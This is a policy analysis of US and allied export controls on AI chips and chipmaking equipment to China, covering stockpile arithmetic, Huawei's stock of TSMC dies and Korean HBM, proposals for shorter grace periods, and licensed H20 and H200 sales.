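# Keeping chip export controls effective after a rival state has stockpiled chips and chipmaking equipment

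## What a stockpile is and which parts of it a government can still reach

An export control is a rule that requires a government licence to send specified goods, software, technology or services to specified countries or buyers. Since the late 2010s the United States has used export controls to keep the most advanced computer chips, and the machines that make them, out of China. Japan and the Netherlands, which build many of those machines, have added narrower controls. These controls apply to deliveries, so by themselves they do little about goods that have already arrived. Chinese companies already hold a large stockpile of finished chips, unpackaged silicon, memory, chipmaking machines and spare parts.

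Buyers build up much of a stockpile in the months between the first rumour of a control and the day it takes effect. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger*, a study from a Washington think tank, describes Chinese chipmakers going on a "shopping spree" for Dutch and Japanese machines during the long wait for those countries' controls. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) adds that slow rule-making gives buyers advance warning, and that general licences can let some sales continue after a rule takes effect. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* (2025), a congressional investigation of the five largest toolmakers, put Chinese spending on their products and services at $38 billion in 2024, 66% more than in 2022. That sum includes ordinary purchases for working factories, so it is only an upper limit on stockpiling.

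### How an AI chip is made

Making an AI processor takes more than 1,000 steps across many countries, according to *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021). First, engineers at a company such as Nvidia or Huawei design the circuits, using electronic design automation (EDA) software and circuit blocks licensed from other firms. The United States supplies 68% of that software and licensed design, according to Evertiq's *Global semiconductor supply chain remains concentrated, exposing bottlenecks* (2025). Many design companies own no factory, so they send the design to a foundry, a contract manufacturer such as TSMC in Taiwan or SMIC in China.

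The foundry builds the circuits in layers on a silicon disc called a wafer. Lithography machines print each layer's pattern with light, and other machines deposit thin films, etch them and measure the result. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, and the Dutch government has kept them out of China since 2019. The most advanced lithography machines China has been able to buy are immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which shine the light through a film of water.

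Five companies hold 80–85% of the world market for chipmaking tools: ASML, Tokyo Electron in Japan, and Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research in the United States. Tools make up 70–80% of the capital cost of an advanced factory, according to *Protecting the Foundation*, McGuire's (2025) testimony to a House subcommittee. He estimates that a factory with only Chinese equipment could probably make 90-nanometre chips, a generation that first went on sale in 2004. The toolmakers also depend on their own suppliers. For example, the German firm Zeiss is ASML's sole supplier of lenses and mirrors.

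A wafer yields dies, the pieces of silicon that carry a chip's circuits and must be packaged with memory to make a usable processor. Venkat Somala of the research group Epoch AI describes the finished processor in *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026). One or more logic dies do the arithmetic, stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside them hold the data and feed it in, and both sit on an interposer, usually a slab of silicon with very dense wiring. Packaging, the work of joining these parts, is concentrated in East Asia. Three firms, SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States, control 97% of HBM wafer production, and HBM accounts for half the production cost of an AI chip, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026). Because logic and memory come from different production lines and meet only at the packaging stage, a country can have plenty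 of one and run short of the other.

### The US controls and their legal tools

In 2019 the United States barred American suppliers from selling to Huawei without a licence, and in 2020 it did the same for SMIC. In October 2022 it went beyond single companies and restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to all of China. It tightened these controls in October 2023 and added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in December 2024. According to TrendForce, a market research firm, Japan has required licences for 23 categories of chipmaking equipment since July 2023, and the Netherlands requires them for the more advanced immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. Since 2025 the United States has both tightened and loosened its controls. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) records President Trump's announcement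 in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell China its second-best AI chip, the H200.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces most of these rules. One of its main tools is the Entity List, which names foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. BIS often reviews applications under a presumption of denial, which means it refuses them unless the applicant shows good cause. A business can escape these restrictions if a listed company sells it and BIS does not list the new company. Huawei sold its Honor business to a Chinese government consortium in November 2020, BIS did not list the new company, and Honor resumed partnerships with American firms. A countrywide control avoids this problem because it covers every buyer in the country.

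Two further tools matter for stockpiles. The foreign direct product rule extends US controls to goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment. In December 2024 BIS expanded it to cover chipmaking machines that contain a chip made with US technology, which according to AI Frontiers includes practically the whole supply chain outside China. BIS then exempted firms with headquarters in Japan, the Netherlands and other countries with similar controls, so the broadest US power over machines does not apply to ASML and Tokyo Electron. The other tool is the is-informed letter, with which BIS imposes a licence requirement on a particular company immediately, without publishing a rule. This speed helps against stockpiling because buyers have no announced date to buy ahead of.

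### Five kinds of stock

Finished chips are the part of a stockpile that depends least on foreign supplies. Once they are installed in a Chinese data centre with power, cooling and working software, they can keep running without further imports. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) identifies the resulting gap in chip controls, which rely on some way to verify who uses a chip, and for what, after the sale but do not provide one.

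A logic die without memory and packaging is of no use for large AI models, so Huawei's store of Taiwanese dies did not alone determine how many processors it could build. Memory also needs a compatible die. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes in generations, and an old stack may not fit a new processor.

A shortage of one part can leave stocks of another unused. Suppose, for illustration, that each processor takes two dies and eight stacks of memory. With D dies and M stacks, a company can build the smaller of D/2 and M/8 processors. If it has 1,000,000 dies and 2,000,000 stacks, it can build 250,000 processors, which uses only half its dies. Another 2,000,000 stacks would double its output, but more dies would not increase it.

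Chipmaking machines need the most continuing outside support. Chipmakers rely on toolmakers for installation, calibration, repair, software updates and technical advice, and they need a steady supply of materials such as light-sensitive lithography chemicals. American companies stopped supporting advanced Chinese factories after BIS restricted such support, but McGuire testified that Dutch and Japanese firms still had staff on site in late 2025. A stock of machines can also be too small for its owner's plans. According to an analysis cited by AI Frontiers, CXMT, China's leading memory maker, has probably bought enough equipment to produce HBM through 2026 or 2027, but will then struggle to raise volumes or move to newer generations.

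For a while, spare parts are the most self-sufficient item on the list. But each part fits only certain machines, someone has to know how to install and calibrate it, and every replacement uses up stock. Some components can also be used to build new machines. Researchers at CSET, a centre at Georgetown University, noted that toolmakers buy many complex components from outside suppliers and assemble them, so a Chinese toolmaker that can import the same light sources and optics saves years of development.

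### The arithmetic

A simple equation keeps track of any of these stocks:

S(t+1) = (1 − d)·S(t) + F

S(t) is the stock at the start of year t, d is the share that fails or goes out of use each year, and F is the number of new items that are added during the year through licensed sales, smuggling or domestic production.

With an annual loss rate of d = 10% and no inflow, an illustrative stock of 1,000,000 chips falls to 900,000 after one year, 810,000 after two and 729,000 after three. An inflow of 100,000 chips a year would hold the stock at a million. Suppose the leading country also starts with a million chips but doubles its stock every year.

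| Year | Rival's stock, no inflow | Rival's stock, 100,000 a year | Leader's stock | Rival as share of leader, no inflow | Rival as share of leader, 100,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 900,000 | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 45% | 50% |
| 2 | 810,000 | 1,000,000 | 4,000,000 | 20% | 25% |
| 3 | 729,000 | 1,000,000 | 8,000,000 | 9% | 12.5% |

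After three years, the unreplenished stock has fallen to about 9% of its starting size relative to the leader's (0.729 ÷ 8). Most of that fall comes from the leader's growth and very little from wear. Even a rival that replaces every dead chip drops to 12.5%. To keep pace, the rival would also have to double its stock each year, which takes an annual inflow of (1 + d)·S, or 1.1 million chips in the first year, 2.2 million in the second and 4.4 million in the third.

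Doubling is, if anything, a cautious assumption. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, measured in H100-equivalents (the number of Nvidia H100 processors with the same peak speed). At that pace the 9% would be under 3%. The estimate covers the world rather than the United States alone, but five American companies own over 70% of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, a falling share. That count leaves out smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese firms rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes both and puts China's share at about an eighth of the world's supply. The chips' location matters for policy because a foreign government can cut off a customer's access to a rented data centre on its territory, but not to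 chips in China.

The value of d is much less certain. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* gives a useful life of one to three years and quotes an unnamed Google architect on the damage from heat and electrical stress. If a third of the chips are lost each year, the illustrative million shrinks to about 296,000 in three years. The evidence for longer lifespans is anecdotal but comes from chips in actual use. The blogger Sean Goedecke notes that Google has eight-year-old AI chips in production, that the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with Nvidia's 2020 A100 chip, and that one user of an academic cluster reported less than 20% failures in six years. That last figure works out at under 4% a year. An analyst quoted in Ma (2025), *What happens to old AI chips?*, likewise thinks that old chips stay useful and lose value slowly.

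Some of the disagreement is about economics rather than breakage. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* argues that an old chip becomes uneconomical once a new one does far more work for the same electricity. That holds for operators who can buy the new chip, but a Chinese company that can't has good reason to keep the old one running. The low values of d therefore seem the better guess for a country under embargo.

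### What the equation leaves a government to do

The direct option is to cut F. In the example, a complete stop shrinks the rival's stockpile by 271,000 chips over three years. But if the rival has warning and imports an extra 372,000 chips before the ban starts, it will still have a million when the three years are up. Competing suppliers will also undo the ban if only one country acts. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that non-American toolmakers substantially increased their revenue from restricted Chinese companies as Washington tightened the rules on American toolmakers. A ban would also be expensive for industry, since China supplied 39% of the five toolmakers' combined revenue in 2024.

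A government can also try to raise the loss rate, d. At a constant inflow F, the stock settles at F/d, so if losses double from 10% to 20% while 100,000 chips a year keep arriving, the stock falls from a million towards 500,000. After three years it is 756,000, almost as low as under a complete embargo. A foreign government has no obvious way to raise d for finished chips, but it can for machines, by withholding servicing and parts. Senior members of both parties in Congress asked for restrictions of that sort in a letter that Business Standard (2026) reported. Losing machines also reduces the stock of chips, because the machines' output is part of F for chips, and a factory that loses a tenth of its working capacity delivers fewer processors every year from then on.

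Restrictions on use are meant to reduce the share of S that does useful work, not S itself. For example, General Prohibition 10 makes it an offence under US law to use or service an item exported in breach of the controls. Location verification, a technical or physical check that a chip is where its owner says it is, can expose diverted chips. These measures affect companies with something to lose outside China much more than other companies. Where the stock consists of unfinished parts, such as the dies that lack memory, withholding the missing component works until the rival finds or makes it.

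The remaining option is to wait for the stockpile to become obsolete, which requires nothing from allies and accounts for most of the fall to 9% in the table. This depends on the leader's continued growth and on refusing to sell the rival newer chips, since every such sale goes back into F. Waiting also doesn't limit uses that need a fixed amount of computing. A weapons laboratory whose simulations fit on 700,000 chips can run them just as well in the third year as in the first, however many chips the leader has bought.

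## Huawei's stock of Taiwanese dies and Korean memory

Huawei designs China's leading AI processors, the Ascend line. TSMC made them in Taiwan until 2020, when US controls ended that business and left Huawei dependent on SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker. Even so, many of the processor dies in the Ascends that Huawei sold in 2024 and 2025 came from TSMC, and most of the memory came from South Korea. Huawei obtained the dies by deception, and Chinese firms bought most of the memory in the months before the United States restricted it.

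### How the dies reached Huawei

Huawei gave its design to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that could still order from TSMC, and Sophgo passed it on to TSMC, according to TechSpot's summary of Reuters reporting. The House Select Committee on China wrote in a 2026 letter to BIS that Sophgo ordered about $500 million worth of wafers in 2023 and 2024 as if the product were its own, and that a front company could at that time simply lie to a foundry about a chip's specifications and final user.

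The scheme came to light in October 2024, when TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, found a TSMC die inside Huawei's Ascend 910B. TSMC then suspended shipments to Sophgo (Claims Journal, 2025). The US government asked TSMC to stop supplying Chinese customers with AI chips made at 7 nanometres or better, according to MERICS's *Export control breach reveals China’s continuing struggle to produce high-end semiconductors*.

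By then Huawei had more than 2 million dies, according to government officials cited in CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimate more than 2.9 million in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis. TechInsights opened one of Huawei's newer Ascend 910C chips and found dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to a letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025). This contradicts Anton Shilov's earlier objection, in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*, that the 910C had nothing to do with TSMC. A teardown can show where the parts came from but not how many Huawei has, so the range of two to three million still rests on unnamed officials and SemiAnalysis's own estimates.

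Based on figures that sources gave CSIS, SMIC would have needed about nine months of its entire 7-nanometre output to make 2.9 million working dies, with nothing left over for Huawei's phones. The sources said that SMIC was producing 20,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres, and that each wafer holds about 80 Ascend dies, of which about 16 work fully. At that yield, 2.9 million working dies take about 181,000 wafers. The *Financial Times* reported a yield of 40% instead of 20%, which would halve the time, but CSIS's sources disputed the higher figure.

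Export rules let BIS fine a company up to twice the value of an illegal sale, which for $500 million of wafers comes to $1 billion. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of that much or more (Japan Times, 2025). BIS typically begins by sending a proposed charging letter, and the company has 30 days to respond, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei*. In August 2026 the House committee still called the penalty "potential".

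BIS sometimes accepts less than the maximum penalty. In 2023, Seagate agreed to pay $300 million, about 27% of the value of the $1.1 billion in hard disk drives it had shipped to Huawei. Applied Materials paid the maximum in February 2026, about $252 million, which was twice the value of its illegal shipments of chipmaking equipment. According to BIS (2026), that was the second-highest penalty in the agency's history. Fines may make foundries more careful with future customers, but they don't reduce the stock Huawei already has.

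### Buying memory before the rule

On 2 December 2024 BIS announced a countrywide control on high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The control covers HBM2E and all newer generations, according to Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance*, an analysis written that month. Huawei's 910B used HBM2E from Samsung, and no Chinese company could make HBM2E at the time.

Chinese buyers had months of warning. Bloomberg reported the leaked American plan in August 2024, four months before the rule, and the think tank IFP dates the leak to nearly six months before it. Huawei, Alibaba and other chip designers had reportedly been building up stocks since early that year. Industry sources told CSIS that Huawei had stockpiled enough memory for at least a year of its planned production, mostly from Samsung and possibly through shell companies.

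BIS then gave suppliers until 31 December to comply. Rhodium Group predicted a "furious rush" in those weeks, and SemiAnalysis's figures suggest it happened. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung supplied China with 11.4 million stacks in all, 7 million of them between the announcement and the deadline. With other suppliers and routes included, their estimate rises to 13 million. Samsung had a commercial reason to sell because it had failed to win a place in the supply chain for Western AI chips.

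The 7 million figure is open to some doubt. Patel and colleagues place the surge in the one-month gap, but they also write that Samsung exported as much as it could "in that one quarter", which would include October and November. If much of the memory left Korea before 2 December, the deadline did less damage than the figure implies, and the leaks did more.

Chipmakers had similarly bought machines ahead of the rules. According to Rhodium Group, the average price of ASML's non-EUV lithography systems rose by roughly 20% worldwide between early 2022 and early 2024, while the average price of the lithography systems that China imported rose by more than 200%. Most of the difference came from a shift towards more advanced models. CSIS's sources describe two Chinese companies, SiEn and Pensun, that bought American tools on the principle of "buy everything you can, while you can", although they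 had too few customers to keep them all in use. The two companies sold the surplus to SMIC in early 2025.

### How many processors the stocks could make

An Ascend 910B contains one computing die, and a 910C contains two of the same die. The original Ascend 910 had four stacks of memory for its one die, and SemiAnalysis's figures imply that a 910C has eight, so each die needs four stacks. Industry sources told CSIS that about 75% of 910Cs survived packaging. The last column of the table applies that rate and assumes that when a package fails, both its dies and its memory are lost.

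| Stock | Quantity | 910Cs before packaging losses | 910Cs after losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC dies, officials cited by CSIS | 2.0 million | 1.00 million | 0.75 million |
| TSMC dies, Patel and colleagues | 2.9 million | 1.45 million | 1.09 million |
| Samsung memory | 11.4 million stacks | 1.43 million | 1.07 million |
| All foreign memory | 13.0 million stacks | 1.63 million | 1.22 million |
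| All foreign memory without the 7 million | 6.0 million stacks | 0.75 million | 0.56 million |

A million 910Cs is a substantial number, but each is weaker than Nvidia's H100. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, found that the 910C performs about 60% as well, according to CFR, a New York think tank. CSIS says this figure is for running finished models, and that DeepSeek considered the chip unattractive for training new ones.

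China had 13 million stacks of memory, slightly more than the 11.6 million that the 2.9 million Taiwanese dies needed. The remaining 1.4 million stacks were enough for 350,000 more dies, which SMIC could make in about five weeks at the output and yield that CSIS reported. After that, every additional processor needed new memory. Memory became the limit because China was making a growing number of its own dies but almost no HBM.

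Patel and colleagues forecast that Huawei would ship 805,000 Ascend chips in 2025, including 653,000 of the 910C. It shipped 507,000 in 2024, mostly 910Bs. They expected CXMT to make about 2 million memory stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 of the 910C. They estimated that Huawei could make more than 5 million that year if it had unlimited memory.

The 5 million figure looks high. Reaching it would take more than 13 million working dies, including those lost in packaging. Patel and colleagues assume SMIC needs to set aside at most 20,000 wafers a month for Ascends. At 80 dies per wafer, that is about 19 million dies a year before defects, so SMIC would need a yield of about 70%, well above even the 40% that CSIS's sources disputed.

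But memory is still the tighter limit even under much more pessimistic assumptions about SMIC. At a 20% yield, 20,000 wafers a month would give 3.8 million working dies a year, which would need about 15 million memory stacks. CXMT's 2 million stacks would be enough for 500,000 dies. SMIC could therefore give Huawei only a sixth of those 20,000 wafers a month and still make more dies than CXMT could supply with memory.

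### The forecast and the evidence from 2026

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to run out of foreign memory by the end of the year and TSMC dies by about June 2026. Their shipment figures make both dates plausible. If all the 2024 units were 910Bs, the two years' shipments contain about 2 million dies and 7.9 million memory stacks. With packaging losses at CSIS's rate, Huawei would have used 2.6 million dies and 10.5 million stacks. That leaves around 300,000 Taiwanese dies, plus whatever SMIC had made, and 2.5 million stacks, though other Chinese chip designers will have used some of those stacks.

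In deciding to allow sales of Nvidia's H200, the White House considered estimates of "a few million" 910Cs in 2026, according to a Bloomberg report cited in the House committee's December 2025 letter. Those estimates are about ten times what Patel and colleagues thought domestic memory would allow.

Evidence from 2026 supports the direction of the memory forecast, though not necessarily its size. *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (China Economic Review, 2026) reports that in September Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for its new Ascend 950DT card, 20% to 50% more than two months earlier. Its rival Cambricon had raised prices by 20% to 30%, and both increases followed a steep rise in the cost of HBM. The same month, Huawei brought forward its schedule for new chips but admitted that supply could not keep up with demand, according to *Huawei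 pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026). *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM* (Peddie, 2026) reports that in early December the company asked prospective customers for the next model, the Ascend 960DT, to find their own HBM, which suggests that Huawei was short of memory.

None of this shows how many processors Huawei made. Prices also rise when demand grows, and Chinese demand for domestic chips has grown as Nvidia has lost ground. Eric Xu, a senior Huawei executive, said in the autumn that Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). That could be true even if Huawei's output had fallen. Huawei has also shipped processors with its own brand of HBM without saying who made the memory (Downing, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, 2026). The memory could come from old stock, smuggling or an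 unidentified domestic line, and each would have different implications for the controls.

China has begun making its own HBM, but only in small quantities. CXMT was making small amounts of HBM3E, a generation well ahead of HBM2E, by August, according to The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. Popa (2026), in *CXMT to start AI memory production*, reports that in October the company planned to start regular production within two months, although only 20% to 30% of its chips worked, against about 70% at SK Hynix. At those yields, CXMT has to start 2.3 to 3.5 times as many chips as SK Hynix for each one that works. Hess (2026), in *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market*, sees the decision to go ahead as a sign of how short of memory China is. In late November, no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume, according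 to Downing.

Huawei is also designing its own memory, and its researchers are due to present a custom stack at a chip conference in February 2027. The stack's interface is 4,096 bits wide, twice the width of the newest standard generation, HBM4. Memory bandwidth is the number of connections multiplied by the speed of each one, so the stack could match HBM4 with each connection running at half the speed. That could suit a country with less advanced memory factories. But the method requires stacking and bonding five whole wafers, and a conference paper doesn't show that Huawei can produce the design in volume.

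SMIC's role in 2026 is harder to judge. Patel and colleagues had expected it to stop being the bottleneck by the end of 2025. But the House committee's letter cites a November 2025 *Wall Street Journal* report that the Chinese government was rationing SMIC's capacity to put Huawei's orders first. FDD (2026), an April brief from a Washington think tank, said another Chinese foundry, Hua Hong, was reportedly set to take over some of SMIC's work on Huawei's AI chips. Both reports suggest that advanced dies were scarce in China as a whole, even if Huawei, which had priority, was shorter of memory than of dies.

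### Closing the gap between announcement and enforcement

The simplest change would be to make a control take effect on the day BIS publishes it. If Patel and colleagues are right about the 7 million stacks, a same-day rule in December 2024 would have left China with 6 million, enough for 1.5 million dies. Nearly half of the Taiwanese dies Huawei had already received would then have had no memory. BIS can write rules this way, as it did with its rule on Nvidia's H200, which took effect on 15 January 2026, the day the Federal Register published it. But that rule loosened controls, so it gave buyers no reason to rush and is little evidence of how suppliers would cope with a sudden ban.

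A shorter grace period would provide part of the benefit. If the 7 million stacks were shipped evenly over the 29 days from 2 to 31 December, about 240,000 went out each day, enough for 30,000 processors, and a one-week deadline would have let through about 1.7 million. The actual reduction would probably have been smaller, because a supplier with finished memory in its warehouse can ship most of it in the first few days.

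Neither change would have affected purchases made before the announcement, which SemiAnalysis's figures put at up to 6 million stacks. A same-day rule might have increased these purchases, because buyers who expect no grace period have more reason to act on a rumour. Secrecy therefore matters at least as much as the deadline. CSIS blames the early purchases on a slow debate between US agencies, which it compares to "attacking without the surprise".

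A control is hard to keep secret when allies have to agree to it, as with the controls on machines. Secrecy should be easier for memory, because only three companies make nearly all HBM. BIS could in principle have stopped nearly all sales by sending each company an is-informed letter while it drafted the public rule, provided that US law already reached memory made in Korea. Washington can approach a single supplier quickly, as it did with its request to TSMC after the Sophgo discovery. Congress has since taken up the stockpiling problem for machines with an anti-stockpiling condition in the MATCH Act.

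Sudden rules hurt suppliers that have done nothing illegal. A Korean company with signed orders and finished goods would have to break its contracts immediately, and Samsung had few other customers for this memory. The United States also needs that company's help afterwards. Patel and colleagues, who want stricter controls, call cooperation with South Korea critical for enforcement. Rhodium Group likewise thought the success of the December rules would depend on partner governments, which China was already pressing not to join.

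But a government can honour existing contracts without allowing unlimited sales. It could exempt goods already on their way and cap other deliveries during the grace period at the supplier's usual monthly volume. If Samsung shipped its other 4.4 million stacks evenly over the first eleven months of 2024, a cap at that rate would have allowed 400,000 stacks in December, enough for 50,000 processors. The 7 million stacks it actually shipped that month were enough for 875,000. Samsung would have lost revenue, but mostly from orders prompted by the announcement, and such orders have a weaker claim to protection than older contracts.

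BIS drew a similar line in August 2025, when it withdrew the licensing exemption for foreign companies that own chip factories in China. It gave them 120 days to apply for licences and said it intended to approve supplies for existing operations but not for expansion or better technology (BIS, 2025). This line is easier to administer for a few known factories than for memory that passes through distributors, and 120 days gives buyers a long time to stockpile. For memory, the cap would have to start on the day it is announced.

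### Checking a foundry's customers

The purchase of the dies was already illegal, so better timing would not have stopped it. In January 2025 BIS responded with the Foundry Due Diligence Rule. Foundries and packaging companies must now presume that any chip made with 16-nanometre technology or better is a restricted AI chip and needs a licence, unless it qualifies for an exception, such as the one for designers on an approved list. Foundries also have to file vetting forms and quarterly reports. Sophgo could get its order through by describing the chip falsely, but an unapproved designer now has to overcome the presumption that its chip is restricted.

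According to Shilov, the die that TSMC made for Sophgo was the original Ascend 910 design, which TSMC had manufactured for Huawei until September 2020. If so, TSMC could also have exposed Sophgo by comparing the design with its own files before making any wafers. CSIS, however, identifies the die as the newer 910B. CSIS also points out that a designer on an approved list could be tempted to order on Huawei's behalf.

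The foundry rule's legal force has been uncertain since May 2025, when the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a broader regulation containing the worldwide licence requirement that the foundry rule relied on. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren argued that this decision had inadvertently removed the requirement that made the foundry rule effective. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of export controls at the Commerce Department, had testified that supplying a Chinese front company would still be a violation. Warren objected that he had not confirmed that BIS was enforcing the worldwide requirement, which is meant to catch orders routed through countries such as Singapore or Malaysia.

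John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee, more cautiously called the problem an ambiguity. He wrote in August 2026 that, as far as his committee knew, TSMC and other foundries had followed the rule since it took effect. He asked BIS either to confirm the requirement in guidance or to restore it with a new rule. Guidance would be quicker and would cost companies that already comply almost nothing. BIS had issued guidance on overseas sales to Chinese-owned companies in May and June, but neither document mentioned foundries.

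### Withholding the missing part

Once the dies were in China, the most effective remaining measure was to withhold high-bandwidth memory (HBM). This works however a rival obtained its dies and, unlike a ban on using the finished processors, doesn't depend on buyers to comply. China's requests in the 2025 trade talks suggest that the control was working. According to Patel and colleagues, China asked the United States to relax its limits on HBM but did not ask for access to TSMC or for lithography machines.

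Patel and colleagues say two companies, CoAsia Electronics and Faraday, supplied China with non-functional chips that carried HBM, even after the December rule. They believe this route closed after they made it public, but that others may exist. A small leak matters more for memory than for dies, because Huawei may already have the dies and needs only eight smuggled stacks to complete a processor.

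Chip designers can use slower, ordinary memory instead of HBM, but Patel and colleagues judge it unsuitable for running leading language models at large scale. The greater threat to the control is CXMT. BIS left CXMT off the Entity List in December 2024, relying instead on countrywide limits on certain tools, although it listed XMC, a smaller HBM developer. CXMT had expected to be listed and had stockpiled several years' worth of tools. Patel and colleagues add that it could still buy advanced equipment from Japan to make the vertical connections through a memory stack, and that Chinese packaging firms could take over some of the remaining steps, so a control on CXMT alone would not be enough.

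CXMT can also increase its output without buying more machines. If it raised its yield from 25% to the 70% that SK Hynix achieves, the same number of wafers would give 2.8 times as many working chips.

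## Licensed sales of Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips

While Huawei was running short of memory, the United States began letting Nvidia sell finished processors to China with the memory already attached. Each sale adds to a stockpile that the export controls were meant to limit. But the Chinese government let in far fewer chips than the United States was ready to license.

### From the H20 to the H200

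Nvidia designed the H20 for Chinese buyers after the October 2023 controls shut out its faster chips. The H20 has about 15% of the peak arithmetic speed of Nvidia's H100, but its memory is faster, so it is much better at running finished models than at training new ones. In April 2025 BIS told Nvidia in an is-informed letter that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and supplies on order that it could no longer use. The Trump administration reversed the decision in July. In August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from the licensed sales.

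By then Chinese officials were discouraging purchases of the chip, and the country's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws, which the company denied. Nvidia reported about $50 million of H20 sales for the quarter that ended in October 2025, compared with $4.6 billion in the quarter of the April letter.

Allowing sales of the H200 is a much larger concession than allowing sales of the H20. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, between six and seven times that of the H20, and more memory than either. According to JD Supra, which publishes law firms' briefings, President Trump's decision of 8 December 2025 to allow H200 sales also covered AMD's comparable MI325X and came with a 25% fee. On 15 January 2026, BIS replaced the presumption of denial for these chips with case-by-case review.

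### The terms of an H200 licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets the conditions. A chip qualifies if it was already on sale in the United States, its memory bandwidth is under 6,500 gigabytes a second, and its total processing performance (TPP) is under 21,000. TPP is the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H200's TPP is about 15,800.

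For each product, the total TPP exported to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to American customers since the product's launch. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, calculates that if 85% of the roughly 2 million H200s Nvidia had sold went to American customers, the limit for China is 0.5 × 0.85 × 2 million = 850,000 chips. AMD's chip raises the total to the equivalent of nearly 900,000 H200s. The exporter must also certify that the sales won't delay any American order or divert foundry capacity from American customers.

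Samples from every shipment must be tested in the United States by an independent laboratory headquartered there. This requirement fits the payment scheme, which also brings the chips through the country. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and Nvidia must import the chips into the United States, where the government collects a 25% tariff, before sending them on to China (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports but allows tariffs on imports, so charging the fee on import is also legally safer.

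The end-user terms exclude military, intelligence and weapons users, as well as companies on the Entity List. They also cover remote use, so a buyer that rents out its chips must screen its customers, and the exporter must give BIS a list of remote users from China and seven other countries. Unless BIS agrees, the buyer may not pass on a model trained on the chips to anyone not disclosed in the licence application. BIS still applies a presumption of denial to sales from outside the United States and to transfers within China, according to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026).

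BIS relies largely on the buyer's own reports to enforce the end-user terms. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, a brief from another Washington think tank, concludes that BIS cannot feasibly control how the chips are used and that some of the computing power will reach military users.

### Ordered, licensed and delivered

Prior (2026), in *$5.4 Billion In Nvidia (NASDAQ: NVDA) Chips Sit Idle In Hong Kong*, puts Chinese demand at 2 million chips, priced at $27,000 each. Washington approved sales to ten companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. It cleared ByteDance and Tencent to buy up to 100,000 chips each, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026).

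Deliveries started slowly. Nvidia first told customers to expect 40,000 to 80,000 chips by mid-February 2026, according to Liang's *H200 exports to China point to controlled easing in US semiconductor policy*. In July, Jeffrey Kessler of the Commerce Department told Congress that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 chips in the summer.

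In November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, gave the first substantial sales figure. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), she said Nvidia had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation in the quarter to 25 October. She also said it had stopped shipping them, but gave no reason. If all of these chips were H200s at $27,000 each, Nvidia sold about 89,000.

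In the same month, two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were stuck in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had not approved large-scale imports (AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026)). At $27,000 each, those chips would be worth $16.2 billion, nearly seven times Nvidia's reported sales. There may be a discrepancy because some chips came through other sellers, because Nvidia had not yet booked the revenue, or because the sources were wrong. The sales figure is more reliable because a listed company gave it to its investors.

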